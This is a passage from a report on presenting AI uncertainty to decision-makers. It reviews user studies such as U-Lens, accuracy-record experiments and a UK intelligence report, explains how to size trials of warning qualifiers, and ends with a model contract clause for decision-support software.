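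The researchers withheld advice at random, and all the advice was sound, so the study tested how people react to missing advice, not whether a threshold removes errors. The group that always received advice also got two recommendations to take an alternative that was no better than the other good option. Irritation at those recommendations might explain part of the experts' reluctance.

### Tying doubt to a check

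A probability could also trigger a task. If it is below 60%, for instance, the engineer might have to check the firewall log before calling anyone. The closest test of this idea concerns long chatbot answers, which may mix a few false statements with many true ones. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks and ranks doubtful passages. For each passage, it explains what might be wrong, suggests a way to check it, such as a web search, and estimates how much effort the check would take.

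Eighteen participants each reviewed two AI-written texts before passing them on to an imaginary teammate. They reviewed one with U-Lens and the other with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same uncertainty estimates, and participants had to make exactly five checks with each.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
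| Checks spent on passages without an error (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct judgments could be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. U-Lens saved effort by directing people to the right places to check, and participants also reported a lower workload. Six worried that it fragmented their reading or drew their attention away from unmarked text, where they could easily overlook errors the system had missed. The participants were 18 to 26 years old and all used chatbots regularly. Because everyone had to make five checks, the study shows where to direct required checks but didn't test whether checking should be compulsory.

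### Showing the track record

A record of a system's past performance is quick to read, but someone has to check which past answers were right. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, published in April 2026, 27 people solved visual puzzles with such a record on the screen. The system's recorded accuracy was about 76%, but the participants' accuracy with its help was only 49.8%. The odds that participants switched answers fell by about 42% for each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, in the answer they had given before seeing the AI's.

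Every participant saw the 76% figure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of seeing the AI's answer. It does show that displaying a good record doesn't make people defer to the AI as much as the record justifies.

A record of a system's past accuracy can mislead unless it covers answers of the same kind as the one on the screen. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend, a figure the screen doesn't show. These percentages don't prove overreliance, because they cover different cases and officials may mostly be agreeing with low-risk ratings. Suppose the software rates 90 prisoners in 100 as low-risk and is right about 95% of those. Its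 overall accuracy would be 87%, which would reassure an official looking at a high-risk rating that is probably wrong.

### Different tasks need different help

The other two experiments in the April paper compared several kinds of help, with 20 people in each group. One used the visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI answer was right for six in ten questions in both experiments.

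| Task and what people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI answer and its explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: AI answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: AI answer and its explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: AI answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
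| Logic: AI answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, AI-written explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, while probabilities helped no more than the answer alone. The explanations may have helped because people can check a written argument by reading it closely. On the puzzles, people shown probabilities scored highest, but the differences between kinds of help were not significant. A rule prescribing probabilities for every task would therefore have left out explanations, the only kind of help that clearly worked.

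The researchers also calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% if software had used the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise. This method needs a fresh test because they calculated the figure afterwards from existing answers. It would also take some decisions away from people, which many of the rules for intelligence and medicine are meant to prevent.

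### What British officials asked for

The needs of senior decision-makers may differ from those of online participants. In 2023 Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute to study how analysts should present intelligence that comes wholly or partly from AI. For the resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed how to respond to a simulated election-security crisis. The officials received results from a plausible but fictional classification system.

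The officials examined the AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they usually do other sources. Some asked how the model had performed before, how its developers had tested it and what data they had trained it on. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and wanted confirmation from other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would use it to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

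Participants' technical knowledge varied widely. Those with technical expertise led the discussion, which excluded others from parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

Hughes and colleagues therefore propose simplifying the technical measures in stages, which they call *dimensionality reduction*. The analyst would start with details such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduce them to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. The analyst would then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating, and use it to help choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the confidence statement. Officials who wanted more detail could ask for a technical annex. Hughes and colleagues also recommend standard wording from PHIA, training, short optional expert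 briefings before major decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems.

This is good evidence of what officials say they need, but not of what helps them decide. The exercise had no comparison group and no right answer, and the officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. Hughes and colleagues expect the extra scrutiny to fade as people get used to AI. The scrutiny could also be excessive if officials reject a sound AI finding they would have accepted from a human source.

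### One rating or the whole distribution?

A single rating conflicts with any duty to show the full range of probabilities. In the outage, a hardware fault has a probability of 21%. Suppose that ordering a spare disk tonight costs £200 and saves £2,000 if the hardware is at fault. Ordering is worthwhile if:

probability × £2,000 > £200

That is true for any probability above 10%, so the engineer should order the disk even though a fault is the least likely of the three causes. "Low confidence in an attack" would be a fair rating of the main answer, but nobody could tell from it whether to order a disk, because a reader can't recover the full distribution from a rating based on it.

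The rating also merges problems that need different responses. A model that has always been right 75% of the time and one that has just dropped from 90% to 60% might get the same rating, but only the second needs an urgent investigation. Because the rating would affect both the probability term and the confidence statement, an analyst could also count the same weakness twice.

Busy people may not understand full distributions. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence given to Britain's COVID-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with statistics and graphs. They propose offering detail on request, but the studies of links and pop-up definitions suggest that few readers will request it.

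A rule could settle this by requiring the main display to show the leading answer and any alternative likely enough to justify a different action, such as the hardware fault. The supplier would keep the full distribution for specialists and auditors. Someone would have to set the probability thresholds for action in advance, which is easier for website outages than for foreign policy.

### Testing a requirement before imposing it

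A regulator or buyer can test whether a requirement improves decisions by trying it on some users first. Software should randomly assign users to see answers with or without the required qualifiers, because otherwise the most careful people may choose the qualifiers, which would skew the comparison. A third group could see answers with extra text of the same length but unrelated to uncertainty, since greater length alone raises users' confidence.

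The test should include answers that the researchers know are wrong. Old cases with known outcomes are the safest source, because no patient or website depends on the result. Both the errors and the hedges should be ones the system actually produced. In the puzzle-piece experiment, hedges that researchers placed using an answer key did far better than hedges based on the model's own uncertainty.

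Suppose that people accept 60% of the wrong answers without a qualifier and 48% with one. With n independent judgments in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this drop of 12 percentage points is:

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.48 × 0.52 / n)

| Judgments of wrong answers in each group | 95% interval for the drop (points) |
|---|---|
| 100, all independent | −2 to 26 |
| 400, all independent | 5 to 19 |
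| 400, ten from each of 40 people | 1 to 23 |

With 100 judgments per group, the qualifier might have had no effect or even done slight harm. With 400, some benefit is fairly certain, though it could be small. A trial needs about 270 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size.

The last row of the table is less precise because one person's judgments resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, collecting ten judgments per person multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 400 judgments give about as much precision as 143 independent ones. Everett and colleagues collected 254 cases from 70 doctors and used a statistical model that accounted for this correlation.

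A test needs to measure acceptance of right answers separately, because a small fall can cancel the whole benefit. In the earlier example, the chatbot is right 80 times in 100, and a user who rejects its answer finds the right one 40% of the time. Cutting acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 48% adds 20 × 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.96 correct decisions per 100. If acceptance of right answers falls by just two points, the user loses 80 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.96. Measuring a change from 85% to 83% to within two points either way would take about 2,600 independent judgments in each group, so it is much harder to show that a qualifier does no harm than to show that it stops some errors.

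The result also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If half the answers in the trial were wrong, the same two changes would produce a net gain of 1.8 correct decisions per 100 instead of none. Researchers can include many wrong answers to measure both rates efficiently, but should then recalculate the result for the system's real error rate. People may also behave differently when errors are rare, so a second trial with a realistic share of wrong answers is worth the expense. It should last several weeks to show whether people stop noticing the qualifier, and researchers should record how long each decision takes.

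### A model clause

This clause is for a contract to supply decision-support software. The buyer would add a schedule listing the decisions the clause covers, with an action level and a check level for each. The clause's parts draw on the evidence above, but nobody has tested them together.

| Text of the clause | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| **1. Scope.** This clause applies to answers that support a decision listed in the schedule. | Warnings on trivial answers, which teach people to ignore all of them |
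| **2. Display.** Beside each answer, the system shows its probability, every alternative above the action level, and the probability that none of the listed answers is right. | Details behind a link, a token rival such as the meteorite, and lists that leave out the true cause |
| **3. Ranges.** For a quantity, the system gives a 90% prediction interval for the individual case. The supplier reports coverage and average interval scores every quarter. | Ranges that describe an average, or that are too wide or too narrow to use |
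| **4. Check.** Below the check level, the system names one check, with its source, threshold, deadline and the revised probability for each result. The user records the result before acting, unless waiting would do more harm. | Doubt that gives the user nothing to do, and conditions that nobody can test |
| **5. Withheld answers.** If the system withholds an answer, it displays the reason and the evidence it found. | Leaving inexperienced users with nothing |
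| **6. Own judgment.** Users record their own judgment first only where a trial under part 9 has shown a benefit. | Anchoring on the AI answer, and an extra minute per case for no gain |
| **7. Track record.** The system shows how often answers of the same kind and similar probability proved right in the past year, and how many cases that covers. | A good overall average that hides poor results on this kind of case |
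| **8. Full record.** The supplier keeps every probability distribution, with the model version, and gives users and auditors access. | Simplified ratings that nobody can trace back |
| **9. Trial.** Before release and after each major change, an independent evaluator runs a randomised trial with known wrong answers. It reports acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, final decisions and time taken. | Qualifiers that satisfy the contract but don't improve decisions |
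| **10. Review.** If a measure does not improve final decisions, the buyer changes or removes it. | Permanent burdens without a benefit |
| **11. Liability.** Displaying a qualifier does not release the supplier from responsibility for inaccurate probabilities. | Using a warning to shift blame to the user |
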